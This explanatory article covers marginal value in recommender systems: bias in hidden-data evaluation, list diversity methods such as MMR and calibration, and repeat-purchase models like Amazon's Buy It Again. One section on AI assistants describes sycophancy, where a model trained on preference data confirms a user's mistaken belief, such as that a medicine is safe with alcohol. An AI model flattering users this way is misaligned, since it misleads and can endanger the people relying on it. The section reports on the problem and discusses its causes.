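# When a matching answer adds nothing: marginal value in recommender systems and reward models

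## Matching what someone likes and adding something for them

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, usually based on what that person and others have chosen or rated. Amazon uses one to suggest products, and Netflix uses one to suggest films. Most of these systems predict taste, and researchers have mainly judged them by how well they do it. But a correct prediction can still be useless, because the person may already have the item or may have been about to get it. Recommender researchers ran into this problem early, and a similar worry has since come up about AI assistants. Their training relies on people's judgements of which answers are better, so an assistant might learn to tell people what they already believe.

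A well-known example of the problem comes from Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, University of Minnesota computer scientists whose group, GroupLens, built one of the first automated recommenders in the early 1990s. It appeared in their October 2012 introduction to the subject in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and The Dish reprinted the passage in a blog post, *Not Recommended For You*. Nearly all supermarket shoppers like bananas, and many buy some. A program that suggested bananas to every shopper would be right most of the time, but it would not help the shopper or sell any extra bananas, so a sensible supermarket would write a rule to exclude bananas from its recommendations.

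The other example comes from an early system of Konstan and Riedl's own, which kept recommending the Beatles' "White Album" to nearly every visitor to an online shop. Everyone who wanted the record already owned it, but the shop had no data on what people owned at home. The album looked like a superb pick because most customers rated it highly and these visitors had never bought it there.

Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues had used both examples several years earlier, in more detail, in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004). Shoppers have bought bananas before and know whether they want more, and the store manager has already put the bananas where nobody can miss them. The album is an even worse recommendation, because people buy bananas repeatedly but hardly anyone buys the same record twice. Riedl also had a shorter version, which Konstan and Terveen report in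 *Human-centered recommender systems* (2021). He said he could make a supermarket recommender with a very high purchase rate out of a printed sign reading "buy bananas and bread".

### Predicting taste from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering, the usual way to predict taste, relies on other people's choices and ratings and needs no knowledge of the items themselves. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011) explains the idea with an imaginary user, Mary. If a group of people shares Mary's taste in the things she has tried, she will probably like their favourites among the things she hasn't.

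The raw material is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the cells in a real one are empty. Ekstrand and his co-authors give a tiny sample, with ratings out of five stars:

| | Batman Begins | Alice in Wonderland | Dumb and Dumber | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 4 | ? | 3 | 5 |
| User B | ? | 5 | 4 | ? |
| User C | 5 | 4 | 2 | ? |

Suppose the program has to predict A's rating of *Alice in Wonderland*. The oldest version of the method finds users who have rated the film and whose other ratings resemble A's, in this case B and C. Because some people rate more generously than others, the method measures how far each rating is above or below that person's average. B averages 4.5 stars and gave the film 5, which is 0.5 above. C averages about 3.67 and gave it 4, which is about 0.33 above. A averages 4, so if B and C count equally, the predicted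 rating is 4 plus the average of 0.5 and 0.33, or about 4.4 stars.

In practice they don't count equally. Each neighbour gets a weight for how closely their past ratings agree with A's:

predicted rating = A's average + [sum of (similarity × neighbour's deviation)] ÷ [sum of the similarities, ignoring sign]

Most shops later switched from comparing people to comparing items. According to dirtysalt's *Deconstructing Recommender Systems*, a set of reading notes that copies out much of the *Spectrum* article, they switched because the distance between two items can rest on thousands or millions of ratings, so it stays fairly stable and a shop can compute it in advance. Newer methods reduce the whole table to a smaller set of abstract taste dimensions.

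All of these methods estimate match, meaning how well an item fits a person's predicted taste. The formula above doesn't include what A owns or watched on television last night. The program can skip films that A has rated, but not those A saw somewhere else and never rated.

### Why hidden data favours the obvious

Trying out a recommender on real people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually test it on old data first. They hide part of each test user's history, give the program the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part.

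A program that predicts ratings is scored on its error. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so one large error raises it more than several small ones with the same total. For a program that produces a list, researchers often use precision, the share of listed items that appear in the hidden data, and recall, the share of hidden items that appear on the list.

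But every hidden item is something the person found without the program under test. In the *Spectrum* article, Konstan and Riedl complained that this kind of test gives a recommender credit for exactly the things people didn't need it for. Suppose 70 out of 100 shoppers have bananas in the hidden part of their baskets, and 10 of the 100 would love a new frozen dish that none of them has heard of. A program that suggests bananas to everybody scores 70 hits, while one that suggests the frozen dish to everybody scores zero because nobody in the old data bought it. In the actual shop, the banana suggestion would change nothing, but the frozen dish would please ten people who would otherwise have missed it.

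That zero comes from the convention of counting an item as wrong if the data contain no feedback on it. Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, objects that this confuses a lack of feedback with a lack of interest. People can only rate or buy what they have come across, and they come across popular things more often. So the test tends to favor programs that recommend popular items, and it gives no credit for finding a good obscure one.

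The most famous contest in the field used a test of this kind. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could beat the RMSE of its own algorithm by 10%. Konstan and Terveen credit the prize with bringing hundreds of researchers into the field, but call it a disaster from the user's point of view because those researchers worked on predicting ratings for films that customers had already watched. They argue that scoring a program on hidden past behaviour favours some of the worst recommendations it could make in real life. *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), by Sean McNee, Riedl and Konstan, had made a similar case, though with informal arguments and no experiment.

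Accuracy still has some value. Ekstrand and colleagues cite a comparison by Yehuda Koren in which the algorithms with lower RMSE were also better at picking out films that users liked from films chosen at random. This is decent evidence that more accurate algorithms also match users' tastes better, but it doesn't show whether anyone needed to hear about those films.

More recent evidence is less encouraging, even about match. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used a dataset in which 51 active users of the film site MovieLens had said how much they wanted to watch various recommended films. They ranked 97 versions of recommender models by the usual hidden-data test and again by the users' stated interest, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely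 and 0 when they are unrelated. For lists of ten films that users were very interested in, the highest tau from any version of the hidden-data test was 0.29. Ignoring ties, that means the two rankings agreed on about 65 of every 100 pairs of models, where chance would give 50. For lists of a hundred films, the highest tau was 0.43, or agreement on about 72 pairs in 100. In the hidden-data test that produced the 0.43, two variants of one method that did very well on stated interest ranked only 38th and 40th. With only 51 users in the dataset, the exact figures could easily shift.

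Hidden-data testing is still the standard method. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that researchers mostly test whether a model can find what the user already found, and seldom whether it could have found something better.

### What the item adds

One fix is to penalise popularity. Herlocker and colleagues suggested dividing the probability that a customer will like an item by the probability that the average customer will. If a customer has a 90% chance of liking the "White Album" and the average customer has an 85% chance, the ratio is barely above 1. An obscure garage band's record, with a 50% chance for this customer and 5% for the average one, gets a ratio of 10 and goes to the top of the list.

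That solves the problem for bananas, but not for the garage band's biggest fan, who already owns the record. Popularity is only a rough clue to what a particular person already has.

A definition that deals with the fan has to include the person's situation. Call this the user state, *s*: what the person already owns, has recently consumed, knows or believes when the item arrives. Let U(*s*) be how well off the person is in that state, and U(*s* with *a*) how well off they are once we add item *a*. The marginal value of the item is the difference:

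V(*a* given *s*) = U(*s* with *a*) − U(*s*)

Match depends on the item and the person's taste, while marginal value also depends on the state. A record predicted to get five stars can be worth a lot to someone before they buy it and nothing afterward, even though the prediction hasn't changed.

V can be zero in four ways even when the match is perfect. The person may already have the item, like the visitors who owned the "White Album". They may be tired of it. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto in which very accurate recommendations make entertainment boring over time. They may have just seen a duplicate or near-duplicate, like the Dick Francis fan in the *Spectrum* article who gets a list of mysteries all by Dick Francis. Or they would have got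 the item anyway, as with the bananas.

Recommending bananas to a shopper who would have bought them anyway adds nothing, even though the shopper values the bananas (leaving aside the trust that a familiar pick can earn with a new user). So in this case *a* has to stand for the recommendation, and U(*s*) for the value of the shopping trip without it, including the bananas.

U is also hard to measure. A shop can record what a customer did after a recommendation, but not what the same customer would have done at the same moment without one. Star ratings and purchases are much easier to collect, which helps explain why researchers kept using them.

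### The same question about AI assistants

An answer can also match a person by fitting what they already believe. For example, someone convinced that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol might ask an AI assistant to confirm it. "Yes" would fit that belief, but if the belief is wrong, that answer could harm them. The valuable answer would then be "no", which they don't expect.

Whether an assistant gives that answer depends partly on its training. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Next they collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person judged better, and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. A formula turns the gap between two scores into the odds that a person would prefer one answer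 to the other. Finally, in preference training, they adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Learning from people's judgements in this way is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Much like the taste predictor in a recommender, a reward model learns from people's choices to estimate which answers they would choose. Preference data don't directly record whether an answer taught anyone anything. The data reflect this only if the people comparing the answers notice the difference and care about it, which they may well do.

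Researchers worry about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the term in AI research to a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, and shows that the term is still unsettled. For example, Lim and Lee switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. Agreement alone doesn't make an answer sycophantic. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, and someone describing a painful experience may deserve acknowledgement more than a list of qualifications.

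The usual explanation for sycophancy is that it comes from the preference data. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), people tend to prefer polite and validating answers even to factual questions, so the reward model learns to score agreeable answers higher. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that training then amplifies this tendency, because agreeing reliably scores well whether or not the answer is accurate.

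Not everyone accepts this account, as is plain from the titles of two other papers, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Sycophancy could also come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, or from what an assistant later learns about a particular user.

In the recommender researchers' terms, an answer that repeats what a user already knows for certain matches perfectly but has almost no marginal value, while an answer that corrects a mistake may have a lot of marginal value even though it matches badly. The question is whether preference training rewards answers for matching what users believe when it should reward marginal value.

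## Redundancy: items that repeat each other in a list

Recommenders usually show people a list, and the items on it affect each other's value. If the list already has a good thriller for tonight, a similar one adds very little. Redundancy is this loss of marginal value when another item on the list already meets the same need. In the formula V(*a* given *s*), the rest of the list becomes part of the user state *s*.

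The Dick Francis fan's list had this problem. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) gives a similar example from Amazon. Someone who has bought many Hermann Hesse books may get five top recommendations that are all by Hesse, with nothing for their interest in historical novels or travel.

This happens because the program scores each item separately and then lists the highest scorers. If two books are very similar, whatever puts one near the top will put the other there too, and the second book's score doesn't drop when the first goes on the list.

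In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), Harald Steck of Netflix imagines a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Without other information, the user is more likely to play any given romance than any given action film, so the most accurate list of ten is all romances. Knowing which films are popular within each genre may not change that. Steck estimated from MovieLens ratings that people are about 2.1 times as likely to play a genre's top film as its tenth. But this user is 2.33 times as likely to pick romance as action (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so they are still slightly more likely to play the tenth romance than the top action film.

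### Penalising near-copies

Search engines had the same problem earlier, since a search for a news story can return ten reports that repeat the same background. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule called maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. It builds the list one item at a time, and at each step it picks the remaining item with the highest value of

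λ × (match with the query or user) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest item already on the list)

λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the rule gives the ordinary ranking by match, and at 0 it ranks items only by how much they differ from those already in the list.

Suppose a Hesse fan's three candidates have these scores:

| Book | Match | Similarity to *Siddhartha* |
|---|---|---|
| *Siddhartha* | 0.90 | – |
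| *Steppenwolf* | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| A travel book | 0.60 | 0.10 |

*Siddhartha* goes first because it has the best match and the list is empty. With λ at 0.7, *Steppenwolf* then scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.33. The travel book scores 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.39, so it takes second place despite a much worse match. With λ at 0.8, *Steppenwolf* takes second place instead, scoring about 0.51 to the travel book's 0.46.

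So a lot depends on λ. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to get an overview, then rewording the query and raising λ to about 0.7 to focus on the important part. When they tried MMR on five undergraduates, four chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task, but five people are far too few to settle anything. They also used MMR to pick sentences for summaries, and had three assessors mark which sentences in 50 articles were relevant. The share of relevant sentences didn't differ significantly between λ values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, so at least in that test, avoiding repetition reduced relevance little.

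MMR is easy to add to an existing recommender, but it is a bit crude. The penalty depends only on the most similar item already listed, so a tenth Hesse novel loses about as much as a second one. The formula also isn't based on an account of why similarity is bad, so it is hard to say how much to tolerate.

### Diminishing returns and picking one item at a time

Another approach is to define a value *f* for the whole list and look for the list that maximises it. A simple *f* is the number of genres the list covers. Adding a comedy then increases *f* by one if the list has no comedies, and by nothing if it already has one.

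Mathematicians call a function with this kind of diminishing return submodular. Take any set of items A, a larger set B that contains everything in A, and an item *x* that is in neither. Then *f* is submodular if

*f*(A with *x*) − *f*(A) ≥ *f*(B with *x*) − *f*(B)

In other words, an item never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it.

This property matters because checking every possible list is impractical. A catalogue of 1,000 films has about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds whichever film raises *f* the most, needs fewer than 10,000 checks. It can produce a much worse list than the best one, because an early pick may rule out a better combination. But if *f* is submodular, is zero for an empty list and never falls when an item is added, the greedy list has at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of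 the best possible list.

To prove this, suppose the best list of ten is worth 100 and the greedy list is worth V so far. Adding all ten films from the best list would bring the total to at least 100, since extra films never lower a list's value. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those films separately must sum to at least 100 − V. So at least one of them would close at least a tenth of the gap to 100, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After ten steps the gap is at most 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, so the greedy list is worth at least 65. For longer lists the guarantee drops towards 63%.

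The original MMR rule doesn't automatically qualify, since its penalty can make an item's contribution negative. But many later methods combine match with a submodular measure of variety, and for some goals greedy selection finds the best possible list. In *DUM*, Ashkan, Kveton and colleagues (2014) describe a user who wants either an action film or a comedy tonight, but the program doesn't know which. Their method considers films from highest to lowest predicted liking and keeps a film only if it adds variety to the list. It takes *Inception* (0.8), skips *Spider-Man 2* (0.7) because the list already has an action film, and takes the comedy *Grown Ups 2* (0.5). If the catalogue also had an *Indiana Jones* film that counted as both genres and scored 0.9, the method would recommend only that film.

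### What readers thought of more varied lists

None of this shows that people want more varied lists. Ziegler and colleagues tested that with members of BookCrossing, a book-swapping website. Their program started with each reader's 50 best matches and kept the top one in first place. For each later place, it ranked the remaining books once by match and once by how much they differed from the books already chosen, then combined the two rankings. It measured difference using Amazon's catalogue of book topics. A "diversification factor" set the weight of the difference ranking, from 0% (the original list) to 90%.

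They first ran a hidden-data test on 10,339 users and about 361,000 ratings. Precision and recall both fell as the factor rose, most steeply between 20% and 40%. This was unsurprising, since the program was replacing likely hits with less likely ones.

Then they surveyed 2,125 members. Each member saw one list of ten books, rated the books individually, and answered questions about the list as a whole. There were twelve types of list, covering six diversification factors for each of two recommenders, one that compared people and one that compared items.

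Members generally gave lower ratings to the individual books in more varied lists. But when the recommender compared items, their satisfaction with the whole list peaked at a factor of about 40%, and at 90% it was lower than for the original list. When the recommender compared people, variety had no measurable effect on satisfaction. Comparing items is probably more likely to produce near-copies, because it looks for things that resemble what the person already liked.

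The rise in satisfaction is weak evidence on its own, because it is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. A separate analysis of the same survey is more convincing. It found that members were happier with a list when they liked its individual books more and when it covered more of their interests, and both effects were highly significant. The lists also needed only small changes, since at factors up to 40% the program replaced no more than three of the ten books on average.

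### Matching the user's usual mix

A designer who wants variety in a list has to decide how much to include. Steck proposed that the list should reflect the proportions in the user's history, so someone who watched 70 romances and 30 action films would get seven romances and three action films in a list of ten. Steck calls such a list calibrated.

To measure how far a list is from this, Steck used a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is a genre's share of the user's history and *q* is its share of the list, then

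miscalibration = sum over all genres of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Steck adjusts *q* slightly to avoid dividing by zero. For the 70/30 user, a list with seven romances and three action films scores 0, one with six and four scores 0.021, and one with eight and two scores 0.028. The last list scores worst because it underrepresents the smaller interest.

Steck's program re-ranks an existing recommender's list in the style of MMR, picking films greedily for a mix of high predicted score and low miscalibration. On MovieLens data, a moderate setting cut the average miscalibration of ten-film lists from 0.677 to 0.274 and lowered recall only from 0.209 to 0.199. The strongest settings lowered recall much more, and at the one Steck used by default it was 0.090, less than half its original level.

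Calibration doesn't maximize variety. An even split between romance and action would be more varied than 70/30, and including children's films that the user has never watched would add more variety. Steck argues for 70/30 mostly on the grounds that it seems reasonable to expect. The experiments used old data, so they don't show whether viewers liked the calibrated lists better.

### Counting only the film that someone watches

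In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) found a case where Steck's proportions follow from a simpler goal. They start from the idea that people use only a few of the items on a list, as when someone choosing a film for the evening watches just one.

In their model, items come in several types, and the user currently wants exactly one type, which is type *t* with probability *p*ₜ. Each item of the wanted type has a random value drawn from the same distribution, and all other items are worth zero. The recommender knows the probabilities and the distribution but not the actual values. It shows *n* items, and the user gets the value of the best *k*.

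Suppose first that the user consumes everything on the list, so *k* equals *n*. Then the expected value of the list is the sum of the expected values of its items. Each item contributes the same amount whatever else is on the list, so the best list consists entirely of the most likely type. Ordinary accuracy scores also add up hits this way, so they favour repetitive lists.

Now suppose the user takes only the best item. If the list has *a*ₜ items of type *t*, its expected value is

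sum over all types of *p*ₜ × *h*(*a*ₜ)

where *h*(*a*) is the expected value of the best of *a* random draws. This has diminishing returns, because the twentieth romance only matters if it turns out better than the other nineteen.

Ziegler and colleagues explained the appeal of variety by analogy with drinks, since people will pay less for a second glass of their favourite than for the first. Peng and his co-authors don't need that assumption. Their viewer never tires of romances and doesn't value variety for its own sake, but the extra romances serve only as spares, and most of them go unused.

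Their main example is Steck's user, who wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Film values follow an exponential distribution, in which most films are fairly ordinary and a few are much better. We assume an average value of 1 and a list with ten slots.

For this distribution, *h*(*a*) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*. The *a*th film has a 1 in *a* chance of being the best so far, and when it is, it beats the previous best by 1 on average, so it adds 1/*a* on average. Ten romances are therefore worth 0.7 × 2.93, or about 2.05. Seven romances and three action films are worth 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83, or about 2.36.

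| Romance / action | Expected value if the user watches only the best film | Expected value if the user watches all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 2.05 | 7.0 |
| 9 / 1 | 2.28 | 6.6 |
| 7 / 3 | 2.36 | 5.8 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.28 | 5.0 |

The tenth romance adds only 0.7 × 1/10, or 0.07, whereas a first action film adds 0.30, so replacing one with the other captures most of the available improvement. Further swaps help less and less, and an even split is worse than seven romances and three action films.

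The 7/3 split is also Steck's calibrated list. The *a*th film of a genre adds *p*ₜ ÷ *a*, where *p*ₜ is the chance that the user wants that genre, and at the best split the last film of each genre should add about the same amount. Here the seventh romance adds 0.7 ÷ 7 and the third action film adds 0.3 ÷ 3, both 0.1. So the number of films in each genre has to be proportional to *p*ₜ.

### How much variety depends on the best items

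That result relies on the exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues show that as lists get longer, with *k* fixed, each type's share of the best list becomes proportional to *p*ₜ raised to some power γ. The power depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how common exceptionally good items are. For the 70/30 user, the shares work out as follows:

| How film values are distributed | γ | Romance share of a long list |
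|---|---|---|
| A few fixed levels, such as liked or not liked | 0 | 50% |
| Evenly between zero and a maximum | 1/2 | 60% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% |
| Pareto with α = 2 (rare films are worth vastly more than the rest) | 2 | 84% |

If values have a maximum, a handful of romances will probably include one close to it, and the remaining slots are better used for action. If values instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, there is always a decent chance that one more romance will be far better than all the others, so it is better to keep adding romances, the likelier genre.

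The first row shows 50% even though the user prefers romance. If the user has a 50% chance of liking any film in the genre they want, each extra film in that genre halves the risk that they find nothing they like. Romance starts out 2.33 times as likely as action to be the genre the user wants, and about 1.2 extra halvings offset that, however long the list is. The best split in a list of ten is six romances and four action films. In a list of a hundred, one or two extra romances barely change the percentage.

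So calibration is right for one shape of distribution. To justify it this way, a designer would need to know how film values are distributed.

The published version, *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the liked-or-not-liked case and relaxes some of the assumptions. In simulations with the same 70/30 user, variety stopped helping once the user consumed a large part of the list. The best list was all romance when the user could watch five films out of ten, and 60% romance when they could watch five out of twenty.

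People are also fussier about some types than others. Supermarkets give ice cream more space than milk, even though far more shoppers want milk. Almost any milk will do for someone who wants milk, but people want particular flavours of ice cream. In the model, a type's share of a long list is proportional to 1 ÷ log(1 ÷ (1 − *q*)), where *q* is the chance that one item satisfies someone who wants that type. If *q* were 0.9 for milk and 0.3 for ice cream, ice cream would get about 87% of a long list, regardless of how many people wanted each.

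Peng and colleagues also tested the idea without assuming separate types, using records from the book site GoodReads. They compared the most accurate lists for 206 readers with lists that covered each reader's range of past books. The varied lists had a lower average value, but their best book was better. However, the values came from a formula based on the readers' past books, and nobody read anything from the lists. The result shows that the argument holds in a more realistic setting, but not how much real readers would gain.

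### Adjusting variety during a session

News readers, unlike film viewers, often read several articles in a row. Song, Sahoo and Ofek (2019) modelled this in *When and How to Diversify*, using click records from a large media outlet. Their model estimates how much a reader likes each category of news, how quickly they tire of it, and how they weigh the effort of searching against picking something from the recommended list. The recommender can then change the mix of articles during the session. A reader may want football at first but be ready for politics after three football reports.

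The recommendations in *When and How to Diversify* were about 10% more accurate than those of optimised alternatives, and about 25% more accurate than those of existing methods for adding variety. So adding variety at the right time doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The researchers also estimated that visitors would read 23% more articles and get 35% more utility, their model's measure of how much readers benefit. Those two numbers are less certain because they come from a simulation rather than a trial with readers.

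### Too much variety

Showing someone more unfamiliar or varied items can reach a point where it stops helping them. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) call this point exploration saturation in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*. They looked for it in about a million film ratings from MovieLens and 19 million plays from the music site Last.fm. They ran four standard recommenders on the data, sorted the recommendations into bands by how varied they were, and compared how well each band did.

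On Last.fm, one recommender got steadily worse as variety increased, while another improved at first and then levelled off. On MovieLens, performance changed less, and any gains stopped early. Users with short histories tended to reach saturation first, so Ayiku and colleagues argue that recommenders shouldn't give everyone the same amount of novelty.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main measure of benefit was whether the list contained the item the user chose next in the old data, so it has the usual bias of hidden-data tests against unfamiliar items. The researchers also relied on natural differences in variety within and between the recommenders, rather than changing variety deliberately, and those differences could have affected the results in other ways.

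The finding about short histories may also come from how the study measures saturation. The study puts a user's saturation point at the first band where the measured benefit fails to rise. With only a few data points per user, that can easily happen by chance, so users with short histories would seem to saturate early even if they enjoyed variety as much as anyone else.

The BookCrossing survey is better evidence for the same objection, because actual readers were less satisfied with the most varied item-based lists than with the original ones. The film model also has cases where any variety makes the list worse. For someone who wants a romance 95% of the time, a tenth romance would add 0.095 to the list's value and a first action film only 0.05, so the best ten films for that person are all romances.

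## Repeat purchases and satiation

An item can also lose its value because the customer already owns something similar, even if nothing else on the list resembles it. Zhao (2016), in *Economics in E-Commerce Recommendation*, gives the example of a customer who buys a camera online and then gets a recommendation for another. The customer may well like the second camera but is unlikely to buy it.

Similarity scoring is part of the reason recommender systems suggest cameras to people who have just bought one, because the products most like a camera are other cameras. Zhao points out that recommending similar items works well for films. Someone who enjoyed a thriller last week may want another tonight, but a camera lasts for years.

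Many recommenders also give extra weight to recent behaviour, which is usually a good guide to what someone wants now. Suppose a customer spends a week comparing cameras and then buys one. Before the purchase, the page views are good evidence that the customer wants a camera. Afterwards, the views are still in the record and the recommender treats the purchase as the newest and strongest sign of interest in cameras, so it scores cameras higher even though the customer no longer needs one.

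### Subtracting what the customer already has

In *Utilizing marginal net utility for recommendation in e-commerce*, Wang and Zhang (2011) proposed scoring products by marginal net utility, which is the marginal value V(*a* given *s*) from the introduction minus the product's price. They used the customer's purchase history as the user state *s*. Phones and computers lose most of their marginal utility after one purchase, so people rarely buy another soon afterwards.

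Products differ in how fast their value falls. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Economic Recommendation with Surplus Maximization*, give a standard formula for the total utility of *q* units:

U(*q*) = (1 − *e*^(−*aq*)) ÷ *a*

Under this formula, each unit is worth *e*^(−*a*) times as much as the one before, so the value falls faster when *a* is larger. If *a* is 3 for phones and 0.1 for loaves of bread, a second phone is worth 5% as much as the first, and a second loaf is worth 90% as much.

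If the first phone is worth $900 to a customer and costs $600, its net utility is $300. The second is worth about $45, so its net utility is −$555. If the first loaf is worth $5 and costs $3, the customer gains from each of the first six loaves. The sixth is worth $3.03, but the seventh is worth only $2.74, less than its price.

A shop can't observe these values directly, but it can infer something about them from the quantities people buy. Zhang and colleagues assume that a rational customer keeps buying until the next unit isn't worth its price. They use a simpler formula, U(*q*) = *a* × ln(1 + *q*), to make estimation easier. If someone buys three loaves at $3 each, the third must be worth at least $3 and the fourth less than $3, which puts *a* between about 10.4 and 13.4. Collaborative filtering then estimates *a* for products that the customer hasn't bought. The assumption about when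 customers stop buying is strong, since people also stop at three loaves because the freezer is full or because they forgot to buy a fourth.

Owning one thing can also make another more valuable. Zhang and colleagues note that a lens may be worth a lot to someone with a compatible camera and very little to someone without one. Zhao therefore considers a matching lens a much more sensible recommendation than a second camera, although the customer may still find it too expensive.

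A formula that only counts purchases ignores the fact that products get used up. It treats a customer who has bought ten bottles of detergent as still having all ten, when nine may be empty. *Session Aware Recommender System In E-Commerce*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Santa Cruz, develops the marginal net utility approach and then accounts for time with a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates how long it takes for something to happen. The resulting model estimates the probability that a customer will make a follow-up purchase of a particular product at a particular time. In tests with data from a shopping site, this and the dissertation's other models significantly raised the share of recommendations that led to a purchase.

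### Amazon's "Buy It Again"

Amazon worked on the same problem for its own shop. *Buy It Again* (Bhagat, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the popular shopping sites examined in January 2014 had a feature that recommended products from the customer's own purchase history. Yet people regularly rebuy toothpaste, cat food and even some electronics, such as memory cards and HDMI cables.

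The simplest approach, ranking products by how often the customer has bought them, can keep recommending products the customer no longer needs. Parents buy nappies constantly for a couple of years, and nappies would stay near the top of their list long after the child had outgrown them.

Letting each purchase count for less as it gets older doesn't solve the problem, because this method recommends toothpaste most strongly to someone who has just bought it and least strongly to someone who is about to run out. Suppose a customer buys toothpaste every 60 days, and a purchase loses half its weight every 30 days. Just after a purchase, the toothpaste scores 1 for the new tube, 0.25 for the previous one, about 0.06 for the one before that, and so on, for a total of about 1.33. Sixty days later, when the tube is nearly empty, the score is down to about 0.33.

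Bhagat and colleagues instead split the problem into whether the customer will rebuy the product and, if so, when:

chance of rebuying at time *t* ≈ Q × R(*t*)

Q is the probability that the customer ever buys the product again. R(*t*) is the distribution of repurchase times, with *t* measured from the last purchase. A camera has a low Q, while detergent has a higher Q and an R that is small at first and peaks after a couple of months.

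They tried four models:

- The repeat customer probability model uses only Q. It divides the number of customers who bought the product more than once by the number who bought it at least once, and ignores timing.
- The aggregate time distribution model uses only R, apart from a filter that removes products few people rebuy. It pools all of a product's repeat customers, because most individuals have rebought any one product only a few times. For most consumables the intervals fit a log-normal curve, which rises to a peak and then has a long tail.
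- The Poisson-Gamma model estimates a purchase rate for each customer by combining their own history with that of the product's other repeat customers.
- The modified Poisson-Gamma model adjusts that rate for the time since the last purchase and multiplies the resulting probability by Q.

The Poisson-Gamma model repeats the mistake of the decaying score in a subtler form. Its estimated rate is

(*k* + α) ÷ (*t* + β)

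where *k* is the number of times the customer has bought the product, *t* is the time since their first purchase, and α and β come from other customers' habits. A new purchase increases *k* by one immediately, so the rate jumps at that moment and then slowly falls.

To correct this, the modified model replaces *t* with the time between the customer's first and last purchases, plus twice the gap between the time since the last purchase and the customer's usual interval. That makes the rate highest when the usual interval has just passed. After two usual intervals, the model returns to the original formula.

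Take a customer who has bought paper towels five times, once every two months. With α = 1 and β = 2, the two models give these monthly rates:

| Months since last purchase | Poisson-Gamma | Modified Poisson-Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Bhagat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a customer who bought paper towels a week ago and detergent three months ago. People usually rebuy these towels every two months and this detergent every three. The repeat customer model ranks the towels first because the chance that a customer ever rebuys them is slightly higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.21 for the detergent. The Poisson-Gamma model also ranks the towels first, because this customer has bought them more often. The two models that use the time since the last purchase both rank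 the detergent first.

### What happened when Amazon tried it

Bhagat and colleagues first tested the models on old data by hiding the most recent week of purchases. For lists of three products, the aggregate time model's precision was 8% higher than the repeat customer model's. The gains over the repeat customer model were much larger for the two models that used the customer's own history, at 32% for the Poisson-Gamma model and 37% for its modified version.

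Amazon never ran the ordinary Poisson-Gamma model in a live experiment, even though it had scored far higher than the aggregate time model in the hidden-data test. Employees who tried it complained that it recommended products too early, and they said the same of the repeat customer model. In a hidden-data test, suggesting paper towels to someone with a full cupboard counts the same as any other miss, but customers find it especially silly.

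Each live experiment ran for 14 days on Amazon's personalised recommendations page, with customers split at random. In the first, one group saw a "Buy It Again" feature based on the aggregate time model, often in place of other recommendations. The click rate, meaning clicks on the page's products as a share of the times they appeared, rose by 7.1%. The second experiment replaced that model with the modified Poisson-Gamma model, and the click rate rose by another 1.3%. Both increases were statistically significant. Bhagat and colleagues say that purchases rose too, but they don't give figures.

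The feature increased clicks even though it often took space from suggestions of new products, which is good evidence that customers want some repeat recommendations. The increase is weaker evidence about marginal value, because some of those customers would have bought their usual detergent anyway.

The model also assumes that purchases of different products are independent. If a customer buys another brand of detergent, the model doesn't lower the score of the usual brand, even though the customer now has enough detergent. Wang and Zhang's account of phones covers this case, because they hold that a purchase reduces demand for similar products as well as for the same one.

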